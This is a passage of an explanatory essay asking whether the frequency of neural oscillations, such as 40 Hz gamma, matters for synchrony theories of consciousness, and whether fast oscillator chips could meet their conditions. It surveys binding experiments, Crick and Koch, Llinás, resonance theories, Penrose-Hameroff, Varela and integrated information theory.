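# Whether oscillation frequency and timescale matter for synchrony theories of consciousness

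## Synchrony, frequency and the gap between brains and oscillator chips

Synchrony theories of consciousness hold that conscious experience, or the unity of its contents, depends on groups of neurons oscillating in step. These oscillations usually run at tens of cycles a second. Pendulum clocks and heart cells also synchronize, as do the electronic and magnetic devices that engineers now build for computing, which run at millions or billions of cycles a second. If synchrony matters to consciousness, it could matter at any speed, or the speed of brain rhythms could be part of what makes them important. The neuroscientists who developed these theories around 1990 had little reason to consider this question, since they were writing about cats, monkeys and people.

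### Oscillators in step

An oscillation is a change that repeats. A clock pendulum that swings out and back once every two seconds has a period, the time one full cycle takes, of two seconds. Its frequency, the number of cycles per second, is 0.5 hertz (Hz). Its phase is the point it has reached in its cycle, measured from 0 to 360 degrees. If the far left of the swing is 0 degrees, the far right is 180.

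Now hang a second clock from the same support. Christiaan Huygens watched two such clocks in 1665, and a weak mechanical coupling through the support drew them into a shared rhythm. This is phase locking: two or more oscillators keep a steady phase difference. The difference need not be zero. Two pendulums that always swing in opposite directions stay 180 degrees apart, and they are locked just as firmly as two that swing together. (Usage varies. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, a review of oscillator-based computing, keep the term "phase synchronized" for the zero-difference case.)

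No two clocks have exactly the same natural frequency, and the difference between them is their detuning. Whether they lock depends on how the detuning compares with the strength of the coupling. In the Kuramoto model, the standard mathematical description, each oscillator speeds up or slows down according to the sine of the phase difference between it and its neighbour. For two oscillators with natural frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and coupling K in both directions, the phase difference ψ changes at the rate

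dψ/dt = (ω₂ − ω₁) − 2K sin ψ

The pair locks if the right-hand side can settle at zero, which requires the detuning to be no larger than 2K. Both oscillators then run at the average of their natural frequencies. *New semiconductor turns billions of spin oscillators into a shared time crystal*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a physics experiment that fits this. Two regions of a very cold semiconductor oscillated at 91 and 69 millihertz when lasers drove them separately, and at 80 millihertz when the lasers drove them together. That is one cycle every 12.5 seconds, far slower than the rhythms usually considered in this subject. The locking condition compares two rates, so it doesn't depend on the oscillators' absolute frequency.

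Neuroscientists sort brain rhythms into frequency bands: delta (below 4 Hz), theta (4–8), alpha (8–13), beta (13–30) and gamma (above 30). The borders are largely historical. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) recounts that Hans Berger saw an 8–12 Hz rhythm in recordings from his son's scalp while the boy sat with his eyes closed, and named it alpha because he noticed it first. When his subjects opened their eyes, a faster and weaker rhythm replaced it, which became beta. Gamma dates from 1938, when Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews reported waves of 35 to 45 per second that they could not yet record regularly enough to analyse. Researchers still draw the borders in slightly different places, so a theory that ties consciousness to a band is somewhat vague about which frequencies it covers.

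### The binding problem

Suppose someone watches a red ball roll past a parked blue van. Anatomists have found more than 30 visual areas in the monkey cortex (Engel, 1998, *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness*), and these areas specialise to some degree. Cells in some respond to colour, and cells in others respond to form or direction of motion. The ball and the van therefore each activate neurons in many places at once. A list of the active features (red, blue, round, boxy, moving, still) would not be enough to work out which colour goes with which shape, yet the observer sees a red ball moving and a blue van standing still. The binding problem is how the brain keeps the features of one object together and separate from those of another.

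A solution to the binding problem may or may not help explain consciousness, depending on how the problem is formulated. Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, notes that some formulations do not mention consciousness, while others directly concern features of experience. A robot that sorts parcels by colour and shape faces the first kind of problem whether or not it experiences anything.

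Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that the answer lies in timing. Wolf Singer's group in Frankfurt and others extended his idea into the "temporal binding hypothesis", as Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe. On this hypothesis, the neurons that respond to the ball fire within a few milliseconds of one another, and so do the neurons that respond to the van, but the two groups are not in step with each other. A neuron's firing rate can then signal a feature while its timing signals which object the feature belongs to. Synchrony would also select some signals over others, because spikes that arrive together excite a receiving neuron more strongly than scattered spikes and so have a better chance of influencing later stages.

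The idea became famous through experiments on cats. Gray and Singer (1989), in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex*, showed the cats bars of light and recorded from areas 17 and 18, two early stages of visual processing in the cortex. The neurons' probability of firing rose and fell with a peak frequency near 40 Hz, closely tied to the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of the tissue around the electrode. Later that year the same group compared sites 2 to 7 millimetres apart. According to Ahmed and Cash, cells at the two sites could fire together with almost no phase lag even when they responded to separate patches of the visual field, and their synchrony was strongest when one continuous bar crossed both patches. Engel reports that one object moving across both patches produced synchrony but two objects moving in opposite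 directions did not, even though the electrodes were recording from the same cells.

This striking result is what the hypothesis predicts, but it does not establish that the rest of the brain uses the timing. Engel conceded this in 1998, and fifteen years later Ahmed and Cash still described the theory as difficult to test directly. The best evidence in Engel's survey that timing has a causal role comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. When experimenters stimulated two sites there with simultaneous pulses, a cat's eyes moved by the average of the movements each site produced alone. When they offset the pulses by 5 or 10 milliseconds, the eyes moved in the same direction but about twice as far. So at least one downstream circuit is sensitive to timing on this scale. But moving the eyes is different from seeing a ball, and much of the early cortical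 work used anaesthetised cats, which presumably saw nothing. If so, gamma synchrony in visual cortex cannot be enough for awareness.

### From binding to awareness

In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch were the first to propose that awareness requires synchrony of this kind. Engel reads them as assuming that synchrony would also be sufficient. Singer's group made the weaker claim that synchrony is only necessary. They reasoned that to become aware of something, a brain has to select it from everything else its senses register, and that synchrony is a way of doing this.

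Their main experiment used binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the subject perceives one at a time. The perceived image can change while the images themselves stay the same. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, studied awake cats with a squint, using mirrors to show each eye a pattern drifting in a different direction. Cats cannot report what they see, so the experimenters inferred it from how the cats' eyes tracked the drifting patterns. Under rivalry, neurons responding to the perceived pattern became more synchronized, and neurons responding to the suppressed pattern became less so. Their firing rates did not differ, so at this early stage of vision, synchrony distinguished the perceived pattern from the suppressed one but the amount of activity did not.

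Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. Their critic Ian Gold had taken them to be defending a "40-Hz thesis", a reading of the theory that has persisted ever since. They rejected it, replying that synchrony was the essential feature. Signals that do not oscillate can also be synchronous, so they saw no reason in principle to restrict the theory to oscillations, let alone to one frequency. They did say that perceptual selection in fact goes with gamma oscillations, and that rhythms in this range may be particularly good at synchronizing distant parts of the cortex.

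The evidence that synchrony is necessary for consciousness is disputed. Valerie Hardcastle objected that the rivalry experiment shows only that synchrony indexes consciousness. Synchrony might reflect some other mechanism that produces consciousness, or it might be a remote background condition, like the brain's supply of glucose and oxygen. Engel and colleagues granted that the experiment could not prove a causal role. Proving one would require abolishing synchrony while leaving everything else about the neural activity unchanged, which they thought very unlikely to happen in vertebrates any time soon. The closest evidence they could cite came from insects, in which drugs that blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates impaired the animals' ability to tell stimuli apart. That evidence concerns discrimination, and applying it to awareness would require a further argument.

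Revonsuo raised a different difficulty, based on his group's experiment in which people fused random-dot images into a single three-dimensional figure. Their 40 Hz activity increased while the figure was forming but not while they went on looking at it. If synchrony is necessary for awareness, it should last as long as the awareness does. Engel and colleagues answered that the subjects were practised, that the task gave them no reason to attend to the figure, and that the measure captured the strength of gamma activity at each electrode but not its coordination between electrodes. These replies are reasonable, but testing the theory still requires a better experiment.

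### The size of the gap

A 40 Hz gamma rhythm completes a cycle in 25 milliseconds. An oscillator running at one gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles a second, completes one in a nanosecond, 25 million times faster. Slowed to 40 Hz, that oscillator would need about nine and a half months to complete the cycles it normally completes in one second.

Real oscillator devices run at a wide range of frequencies. *VO2 oscillator circuits optimized for ultrafast, 100 MHz-range operation* (2025) gives 2 kHz and 3 MHz as typical frequencies for earlier networks of vanadium dioxide oscillators. It describes circuits designed for higher frequencies, because faster oscillation speeds up computation and reduces its energy use. At the fast end, *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* (Awad and Åkerman, 2023) reports complete synchronization of up to 21 tiny magnetic oscillators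 running at 10 GHz.

| Oscillators | Frequency | Duration of one cycle | Speed relative to 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin regions in a cold semiconductor | 0.08 Hz | 12.5 s | 1/500 |
| Neurons in cat visual cortex | about 40 Hz | 25 ms | 1 |
| Vanadium dioxide network, slower example | 2 kHz | 0.5 ms | 50 |
| Vanadium dioxide network, faster example | 3 MHz | 0.33 µs | 75,000 |
| Newer vanadium dioxide circuits | about 100 MHz | 10 ns | 2.5 million |
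| Gigahertz oscillator, for reference | 1 GHz | 1 ns | 25 million |
| Magnetic nano-oscillators | 10 GHz | 0.1 ns | 250 million |

Networks also synchronise quickly. According to Business Standard's *Scientists synchronise 105,000 nano-oscillators in computing breakthrough*, a magnetic array of that size synchronised in about 45 nanoseconds in an experiment published in 2026. At that speed, it could synchronise more than half a million times in succession within a single gamma cycle.

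### Three claims about frequency

Whether this gap matters depends on which of three claims about frequency is meant, and writers on the subject often shift between them. A frequency may be a *correlate* of consciousness, which brains show when they are conscious. It may be a *requirement in brains*, so that a brain that lost it would lose consciousness. Or it may be a *requirement everywhere*, so that no system could be conscious without it.

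If consciousness required a particular frequency in every system, it would require that frequency in brains, and the frequency would then correlate with consciousness in brains. Neither inference works in reverse. Recordings can establish the correlation, but establishing that brains require the frequency takes an intervention, such as removing or shifting the rhythm while disturbing as little else as possible. No amount of work on brains could establish that every system requires the frequency without an argument about what it contributes and why nothing else could contribute it. However, a single conscious brain without the frequency would be enough to refute that universal requirement.

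In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) recorded scalp signals from people who pressed a button whenever their percept switched during binocular rivalry. Bursts of gamma activity preceded the presses and recurred at a theta rate. From these and earlier findings, they proposed that large-scale gamma synchrony is "an oscillatory substrate for the stream of consciousness". Bursts that precede button presses are evidence of a correlate, but calling gamma synchrony a substrate is a much stronger claim. Even if they are right about human brains, we can't yet conclude anything about a system made of something else. Hardcastle's comparison with oxygen also applies here. Human brains need oxygen to be conscious, but nobody concludes that a conscious machine would need it too.

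Engel and colleagues were claiming a requirement in brains, and what they thought brains required was synchrony, with gamma as the frequency that cortex happens to favour. If gamma is useful because it suits communication across the cortex, then a system with different wiring might be better served by a different frequency. Or it might not, if the 25 milliseconds are doing some work of their own. The same three claims apply to synchrony itself, and someone who thinks that synchrony is a requirement everywhere still has to say which features of the cortical kind another system would need to share. There are four main answers:

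- The frequency view is that consciousness needs oscillation at particular frequencies, measured in hertz.
- The window view is that consciousness needs an integration window, the stretch of time within which events combine into one conscious moment, of a certain length or kind.
- The real-time view is that a conscious system's speed must suit the body and surroundings it deals with.
- The relational view is that only the pattern of phase relations matters, so that speeding up or slowing down every process in the system by the same factor changes nothing essential.

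## The view that consciousness needs particular frequencies

The frequency view has a neuroscientific version and a physical version. Neuroscientists who hold it put the frequency near 40 Hz, and they need to show that a brain could not perform the same functions at another frequency. The physical version is based on general facts about signals and matter, so it would apply to an oscillator chip as much as to a brain.

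### What the 40 Hz rhythm was for

A brain can't keep a dedicated neuron for every object it might meet. Genes and early development wire in some combinations of features, and practice wires in others, such as the letters of the alphabet. The neurons that respond to a new combination mostly have no strong connections to one another, so the brain has to link them when the object appears. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) proposed that attention does this by selecting a location in the scene, where feedback makes the neurons that respond to the object fire in "semi-synchronous oscillations, probably in the 40-70 Hz range". On their account, these oscillations then activate working memory, which holds the object for a few seconds.

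Crick and Koch used "40 Hz oscillations" as shorthand for oscillations whose frequency could be anywhere from 35 to 75 Hz on a given occasion. This range came from recordings, mostly in lightly anaesthetised cats. Their theory required correlated firing, and they thought oscillation was the easiest way to produce it. They also thought that the oscillations added no information of their own and only joined existing information into one percept.

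Crick and Koch gave two reasons why 40 Hz oscillations should have more effect than the same number of spikes at random times. The first was that simultaneous spikes have more effect than scattered ones, but this would also hold at 20 Hz or 20 million Hz. The second was that a 40 Hz rhythm may set off 40 Hz "resonances" elsewhere. Resonance only requires the sender and receiver to match in frequency, so a circuit tuned to 60 Hz would respond just as well to a 60 Hz sender. Crick and Koch also suggested that only a few distinct oscillations can coexist, which might explain why people can attend to only a few things at once. The number that can coexist depends on how long the cycle is relative to the scatter of each group's spikes. If the spikes scatter over 5 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for about five groups, as does a 25-nanosecond cycle with a scatter of 5 nanoseconds.

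Their paper also supports a better argument, which they did not make. They reported that the "spotlight" of attention may move to a new place every 60 milliseconds or so. A 40 Hz rhythm completes 2.4 cycles in that time, while a 10 Hz alpha rhythm completes just over half of one. If neurons need a cycle or two to synchronize, a binding rhythm as slow as alpha would be useless, because attention would move on before they had done so. Crick and Koch thought that evolution had strongly favored quick phase locking, and they suggested that the brain achieves it by using pathways with as few links as possible. So there is a case for a minimum frequency in brains, but it rests on a minimum number of cycles per shift of attention. A system whose attention moved every 60 nanoseconds would need a rhythm of about 40 megahertz to complete as many cycles per shift.

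Even in people, the theory allowed that some awareness might not depend on these oscillations. Crick and Koch very tentatively proposed a "fleeting awareness", associated with iconic memory, which holds much of a visual scene for perhaps half a second. This awareness would contain only features that genes or long practice had already bound, so it presumably would not need the 40 Hz mechanism. They added that they were not sure it existed.

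### Llinás and the thalamocortical loop

Rodolfo Llinás, a neurophysiologist at New York University, gave 40 Hz a more central role. His theory concerns the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals to the cortex and receives many connections back, forming loops. Some loops run through thalamic nuclei devoted to a particular sense, and on his theory these supply the content of experience. Others run through the intralaminar nuclei, which connect widely across the cortex, and these bind the content together. When both sets of loops resonate near 40 Hz, their signals coincide in the cortex and produce a single experience. Sensory input adjusts this activity but does not create it, so the activity can continue when the input is cut off.

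Galambos, Makeig and Talmachoff (1981) had already suggested from work on hearing, in *A 40-Hz auditory potential recorded from the human scalp*, that adequate processing of sensory information might require cyclical brain events at 30 to 50 Hz. They described the brain waves that appear between 8 and 80 milliseconds after a sound, which look like three or four cycles of a 40 Hz wave. When they repeated the sound about 40 times a second, the responses merged into one stable wave, because each new response began as the previous one started its next cycle. The wave reportedly disappeared under surgical anaesthesia.

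In 1993, Llinás and Urs Ribary recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of five adults, awake and asleep. Coherent 40 Hz activity was strong in waking and in REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams, and much weaker in deep sleep. A sound reset the phase of the rhythm during waking but not during REM sleep. Llinás and Ribary concluded that the same 40 Hz mechanism produces both waking and dreaming experience, and that in dreams it runs without correction from the senses. Comparing REM sleep with deep sleep is useful because people lie still with their eyes shut in both, but only dreamers are thought to have much experience. However, five people is a small sample, and recordings within the cortex complicate the conclusion. *High frequency oscillations in human and monkey neocortex* describes beta and gamma rhythms that were highly coherent across several millimetres only in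 slow-wave sleep, which is deep sleep.

Llinás's group next looked for a link between the rhythm and the shortest interval people can perceive. Joliot, Ribary and Llinás (1994), in *Human oscillatory brain activity near 40 Hz coexists with cognitive temporal binding*, played listeners pairs of clicks and varied the gap between them. At short gaps, the pair reset the 40 Hz rhythm once and the listeners heard one click. At gaps of about 12 to 15 milliseconds, a second reset appeared and the listeners began to hear two clicks. Llinás interpreted this interval as a quantum of perception, within which the brain binds events into one.

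This quantum is only about half of a 40 Hz cycle, which rules out the simplest picture, in which each cycle is one frame of experience. The agreement between the resets and the reports is still impressive, but both may depend on how fast the auditory pathway recovers from the first click. If the pathway cannot deliver two clicks 10 milliseconds apart as two signals, the cortex will show one reset and the listener will hear one click, whether or not the rhythm binds anything. So the experiment does not show whether the rhythm sets the interval. A direct test would have to change the frequency and check whether the interval changed too.

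### Why cortex runs at this speed

Gamma rhythms arise from the interaction of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Excitatory neurons fire and activate nearby inhibitory neurons, which silence them until the inhibition wears off and the excitatory neurons fire again. Inhibitory neurons can also produce a gamma rhythm among themselves if something keeps them excited. *High frequency oscillations in human and monkey neocortex* supports the importance of inhibition, since the coherence it describes was most pronounced between inhibitory cells.

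How long one round takes depends on the physical properties of the neurons involved. The inhibitory current fades with a time constant of roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds, because the receptor proteins that carry it close at that rate. A neuron's membrane stores charge, so its voltage lags behind its input, often by 10 milliseconds or more. Signals in the thin axons that run sideways through the cortex take a few milliseconds to travel one millimetre.

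A simplified model shows how these delays fix the frequency. Let inhibition start at strength g₀ and decay exponentially with time constant τ, and suppose the excitatory cells can fire again once it has fallen to g₁. Let d stand for all the other delays in the loop. The period is then

T = d + τ ln(g₀/g₁)

With illustrative values of 5 milliseconds for d, 8 milliseconds for τ and 12 for the ratio g₀/g₁, the period is 25 milliseconds and the frequency is 40 Hz. If τ doubles to 16 milliseconds, the frequency drops to about 22 Hz, in the beta band. In 1995, Miles Whittington, Roger Traub and John Jefferys found broadly the same behavior in slices of rat brain, where drugs that prolong inhibition slowed the rhythm. If d and τ were 5 and 8 nanoseconds, the same loop would run at 40 megahertz.

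So a circuit of this design oscillates at 40 Hz when it is made of receptor proteins and cell membranes. This doesn't show that the frequency is unimportant. A hummingbird's muscles and skeleton determine how fast its wings beat, but the beat also has to suit the air, which would stay the same if the muscles became a thousand times faster. For the frequency view to be right, there must likewise be a fixed quantity outside the oscillating circuit that would make a faster or slower rhythm fail.

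### Communication through coherence

The best candidate within the brain is communication between areas. Pascal Fries, who led the rivalry experiment on squinting cats, proposed in 2005 that a neuronal group can influence another effectively only when the two oscillate coherently. According to this hypothesis, called communication through coherence, which he revised in 2015, inhibition returns in every cycle, so a neuron is easy to excite only for a brief part of the cycle. Input that arrives during that part gets through, while later input meets inhibition. A group locked to the receiver at the right phase sends its input at the right time in every cycle, whereas an unrelated group does so only occasionally. In a passage that *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (Hunt and Schooler, 2019) quotes at length, Fries adds that the input that gets through also triggers the inhibition that "closes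 the door" on competing input. The receiver therefore responds to one sender and takes on its rhythm.

Timing of this kind limits the frequency. If a signal takes a time D to travel from sender to receiver, then at frequency f the sender has to run ahead of the receiver's opening by 360 × f × D degrees. For a delay of 5 milliseconds at 40 Hz, that is 72 degrees. If the delay varies by 2 milliseconds between axons, the arrival shifts by 29 degrees at 40 Hz, and most spikes still arrive during the opening. At 200 Hz the shift is 144 degrees, so many would miss it. Variation in delays therefore sets a rough maximum frequency, and the argument from attention sets a rough minimum. The range between them includes gamma, and a brain whose rhythms left that range might well lose the ability to bind new objects or to select between signals. This is the strongest biological case for the frequency view,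 and it may be correct about brains.

But the brain also uses other rhythms. Fries himself proposed that gamma selectively transmits an attended stimulus, beta carries the top-down influence of attention, and a 4 Hz theta rhythm periodically resets gamma. Other models of binding depend less on specific frequencies. *Time Is of the Essence*, a review of timing in the nervous system, lists proposals in which neurons bind through synchrony, a shared frequency or phase, or a shared temporal pattern.

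A more serious problem for a universal frequency requirement is that the maximum depends on f × D, which has no units. Multiplying the frequency by 25 million, as in a gigahertz oscillator, and dividing the delay by the same number leaves the phases unchanged. A delay of 5 milliseconds becomes 0.2 nanoseconds, in which a signal at half the speed of light travels 3 centimetres, about the scale of a chip. The attention argument scales in the same way. Neither conduction delays nor shifts of attention impose a fixed timescale from outside the system, because both would speed up with it. Requiring 40 Hz of the chip is therefore open to the charge of frequency chauvinism, which means mistaking a peculiarity of nerve tissue for a condition on all minds.

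### Crick and Koch in 2003

In 2003 Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer thought synchronized firing, such as the 40 Hz oscillations, was sufficient for the neural events behind a conscious percept. They now proposed that coalitions, sets of neurons that support one another, compete with other coalitions, and that the winner at any moment embodies what the person is conscious of. They thought synchrony probably helps a new coalition compete. The coalition for a single bar in an otherwise empty field faces little serious competition, so the bar might reach awareness without synchrony. A coalition that has already won may also persist without it for a time.

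If synchrony helps a percept to win and can then stop, that would explain why the 40 Hz activity in Revonsuo's random-dot experiment stopped once the figure had formed. But the coalition account counts against the frequency view, even as a claim about brains. The formal retraction concerned only sufficiency, but if a lone bar can enter awareness without synchrony, and a percept can persist after synchrony has gone, then synchrony is not necessary at every moment either, and neither is any frequency of it. Crick and Koch also proposed in 2003 that visual awareness is a series of snapshots, and they tentatively connected the length of a snapshot with alpha and delta rhythms, both much slower than gamma.

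### Signal speed and the size of a conscious entity

The laws of physics do not speed up along with the hardware, so they are a more promising place to look for a fixed quantity. Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, take this approach in their General Resonance Theory. The theory assumes panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least rudimentary experience. Panpsychists face the combination problem, which is how the tiny minds of many particles or cells could add up to one larger mind. Hunt and Schooler answer that entities combine when they share a resonance, because more signals then flow between them, and flow faster. On their view, this happens in a brain but not in a boulder, which remains a collection of very simple minds.

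Frequency enters through what they call the boundary conjecture: the limits of a conscious entity depend on the velocity and frequency of the resonance that connects its parts. They divide one by the other to get the distance that a signal travels in one cycle,

L = v/f

and treat it as a limit on how large the combined entity can be. For gamma waves, they take a speed of 10 metres per second and a frequency of 40 Hz, which gives 0.25 metres. A human brain is about 0.17 metres long, so gamma could unite all of it. To apply the rule to a chip, take a signal speed of 1.5 × 10⁸ metres per second, half the speed of light, which is reasonable for good electrical connections. At 1 GHz the distance is 0.15 metres, several times the width of most chips. In the table below, the brain rows use Hunt and Schooler's figures, and the device rows apply their rule with this assumed signal speed.

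| System | Signal speed | Frequency | Distance per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta waves, human brain | 3 m/s | about 5 Hz | 0.6 m |
| Gamma waves, human brain | 10 m/s | about 40 Hz | 0.25 m |
| Beta waves, human brain | 0.23 m/s | about 25 Hz | 9.2 mm |
| Ripples through gap junctions, mouse brain | 0.016 m/s | 200 Hz | 0.08 mm |
| Oscillators at 100 MHz | 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s | 100 MHz | 1.5 m |
| Oscillators at 1 GHz | 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s | 1 GHz | 0.15 m |
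| Oscillators at 10 GHz | 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s | 10 GHz | 15 mm |

If the rule is right, speed alone does not disqualify a chip. A gigahertz signal crosses a 2-centimetre chip in about an eighth of a cycle, whereas a gamma wave needs about two thirds of a cycle to cross a brain, so the chip is more tightly connected in this respect. The distance a signal travels per cycle shrinks to the size of the chip only near 10 GHz. In the many devices that couple through slower-moving signals, it would shrink to that size at a lower frequency.

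The first reason to doubt the rule is an apparent error in its numbers. Hunt and Schooler's table gives a distance per cycle of 0.0049 metres for vibrations at 613 terahertz in tubulin, a protein in the internal skeleton of cells. Light, at 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, travels only 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ metres in one cycle at that frequency, so a signal would need about ten thousand times the speed of light to cover 0.0049 metres. They list the velocity as "Possibly > c", where c is the speed of light, but known physics allows no signal to exceed c. This looks like a calculation error, because the digits agree and only the power of ten differs. With the corrected figure, a tubulin resonance could unite a region half a micrometre across, which is much smaller than a neuron.

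It is also unclear which speed belongs in the formula. In the table, gamma waves travel more than forty times faster than beta waves, and Hunt and Schooler give a reference for the beta speed but none for the gamma speed. By these figures, beta synchrony could unite only a patch of cortex less than a centimetre wide, yet they count beta among the rhythms that go with mammalian consciousness. They also suggest that shared resonance lets neurons exchange information through electromagnetic fields, much faster than through synapses, and that the field may itself be the seat of awareness. If the relevant speed were anywhere near that of light, a 40 Hz rhythm could unite a region thousands of kilometres across, so the formula gives a brain-sized region for gamma only because they chose the speed of a travelling brain wave.

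My main doubt would remain even with perfect measurements, and it concerns why L should be a limit at all.

Oscillators can keep a steady phase relation over distances far greater than a signal travels in one cycle, because each one only has to lock to its neighbours. Hunt and Schooler include lasers among their examples of synchrony, and a metre of coherent laser light at 613 terahertz contains about two million cycles. If shared resonance combines minds, they need to explain why it would stop doing so beyond the distance a signal travels in one cycle.

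### The slowest shared resonance

In the later paper *The Slowest Shared Resonance*, Young, Hunt and Ericson (2022) shift the emphasis from a single frequency to a hierarchy. They propose that the slowest frequency shared by a set of coupled parts defines the boundary of the conscious entity at each moment, and they predict that this frequency falls as the distance between the parts grows. Fast rhythms would hold together small regions, which slow rhythms would join into a larger whole. The link between the levels is cross-frequency coupling, in which the phase of a slow rhythm governs the strength or timing of a faster one.

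Their evidence comes from rhythms that connect the brain with other organs. The stomach produces a wave about once every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz), and the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm varies with the phase of that wave. The heart rate rises and falls at 0.1 Hz, and this rhythm can synchronize with alpha and beta activity. The eyes jump to a new target three or four times a second, and each jump resets alpha and theta rhythms in the brain. Of these three organs, those closer to the brain have faster rhythms.

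The stomach, heart and eyes fall in the predicted order, but this is weak support because the speed of each has its own causes. The spinal cord fits less well. During preparation for a hand movement, it shows coherence with the motor cortex in the beta and gamma bands, far above the 3 to 4 Hz of the eyes, even though the spinal neurons that control the forearm are at least as far from the cortex as the retina is. Young and colleagues still count the spinal cord among the cases that generally match. They attribute the predicted pattern to lower frequencies traveling faster, but in Hunt and Schooler's figures gamma travels faster than theta, and both travel faster than beta.

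Under this principle, the boundary in an oscillator chip would depend on the slowest rhythm the oscillators share, rather than on their individual speeds. A gigahertz array with no slower rhythm would have a boundary set by its gigahertz rhythm. If a 40 Hz signal modulated the whole array, the boundary would presumably follow that signal and could be far larger. The principle does not require the signal to be at 40 Hz, and the slowest shared rhythm in the human body is about 800 times slower.

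### Penrose and Hameroff's timing rule

Roger Penrose, a physicist, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, tie the duration of a conscious moment directly to a constant of nature. As Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, summarise the theory, it concerns quantum states of microtubules, the protein tubes that tubulin forms inside neurons. These states are superpositions, in which a system is in several configurations at once. Gravity makes them collapse, and each collapse is an elementary moment of consciousness. Penrose's formula for the time until collapse is

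τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed configurations. The more mass is in superposition, and the further apart its configurations are, the sooner the collapse.

This is the kind of law that the frequency view has lacked. Because ħ is constant, a system that ran 25 million times faster would need 25 million times as much gravitational energy for each conscious moment, so it would not be just a sped-up copy of the original. The usual objection is that a brain is too warm for such states to last. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, about 250 billion times too short for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds. Hameroff disputes such estimates, and Jones and Hunt say the debate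 continues.

Even if Hameroff is right, the formula does not favour gamma. Penrose and Hameroff have often used a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds, but they took that figure from research on 40 Hz synchrony and then calculated how much tubulin it would require. A superposition with a different energy would collapse after a different interval, and on their theory the collapse would still be a conscious moment. Hunt and Schooler's rule does not favour gamma either. It caps the frequency for a system of a given size and signal speed, and 40 Hz is one of the values below the cap for a human brain.

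## The view that consciousness needs an integration window of a certain length

To hear the word "boat", a listener has to combine its first sound with its last, which arrives perhaps a third of a second later. A brain that lost each sound as soon as the next one came could not do this, whatever the rhythm of its neurons. A theorist can therefore think the length of a conscious moment matters without thinking the rhythm inside it does. A window of 100 milliseconds fits four cycles of a 40 Hz gamma rhythm or one cycle of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm. A circuit that does not oscillate can also have such a window, if its activity fades slowly enough for earlier input to add to later input.

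Researchers use "window" for two different intervals. One is the interval within which separate events seem simultaneous. Llinás's listeners, for example, heard clicks less than about 12 milliseconds apart as one. The other is the specious present, the longer interval within which people hear successive notes as a tune. William James popularized the term in 1890. Proponents of the view must also specify whether the window lasts a fixed number of seconds, a fixed number of cycles, or however long the system's own processes take to combine events. Only a window fixed in seconds could rule out consciousness in a chip that runs millions of times faster than a brain.

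### Varela's specious present

In a 1999 essay, the neuroscientist Francisco Varela explained the specious present through synchrony. He described three nested timescales. Elementary events, such as a burst of spikes from an inhibitory cell, last about 10 to 100 milliseconds. A single cognitive act, such as recognising a face, takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Over the longest timescale, which covers many such acts, people connect their experiences into a narrative.

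Varela located the present at the middle scale. Neurons in many regions phase-lock, often in the gamma range, and form an assembly. The assembly is unstable, so it soon dissolves and another takes its place. A present moment lasts as long as an assembly takes to form and dissolve, and the sounds of "boat" belong to one moment if they contribute to the same assembly.

The Kuramoto model of two oscillators shows what the time to form an assembly might depend on. A pair that locks approaches its steady phase difference with a time constant of

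t = 1/√((2K)² − Δω²)

where K is the coupling and Δω the detuning, both in radians per second. If 2K is 20 and there is no detuning, t is 50 milliseconds, or two cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm. A detuning of 16 lengthens it to 83 milliseconds. The oscillators' own frequency does not appear in the formula, so an 80 Hz pair with the same coupling and detuning would also take 50 milliseconds, which is four of its cycles. If every rate in the system were 25 million times higher, the pair would lock with a time constant of 2 nanoseconds.

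Varela also held that the length of a moment depends on the dynamics of the assemblies that take part, and needs no internal clock or fixed integration period. This account explains why human experience might come in moments of roughly the right length. It explains less well why a synchronized assembly should be experienced at all, and the synchrony in anaesthetised cats suggests that some such assemblies are not experienced.

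### How integrated information theory chooses a grain

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, requires neither oscillation nor synchrony, but it includes an unusually exact rule for choosing a window. According to IIT, a system is conscious because of the causal power it has over itself as a whole. Integrated information, written φ, measures this power. To calculate φ, one starts with small units that are each on or off and works out how likely each state of the system is to follow every other state. One then divides the system at its weakest point and measures how much the whole specifies about its own causes and effects beyond what the parts specify separately.

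In integrated information theory (IIT), the value of φ, the measure of integrated information, depends on the temporal grain, which is the length of the time step used to describe the system's causal structure. IIT's rule is to calculate φ at every candidate grain and choose the one where φ is greatest. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) uses the same rule to choose the size of the units, with candidates ranging from brain regions down to quarks.

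Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, give a detailed procedure. A coarser unit, like a small one, has just two states. Its state j depends on the last τ states of its constituents, where τ is a whole number of updates:

j = g(u(−τ+1), …, u(−1), u(0))

Here u(0) is the constituents' current state, and the function g assigns every possible sequence to "on" or "off". The sequence always ends at the current update, so the window slides forward and a grain of 30 milliseconds does not divide experience into separate frames. A coarse unit must also be more integrated than any smaller system built from its constituents. Otherwise, one could make a system look integrated by grouping parts that barely interact.

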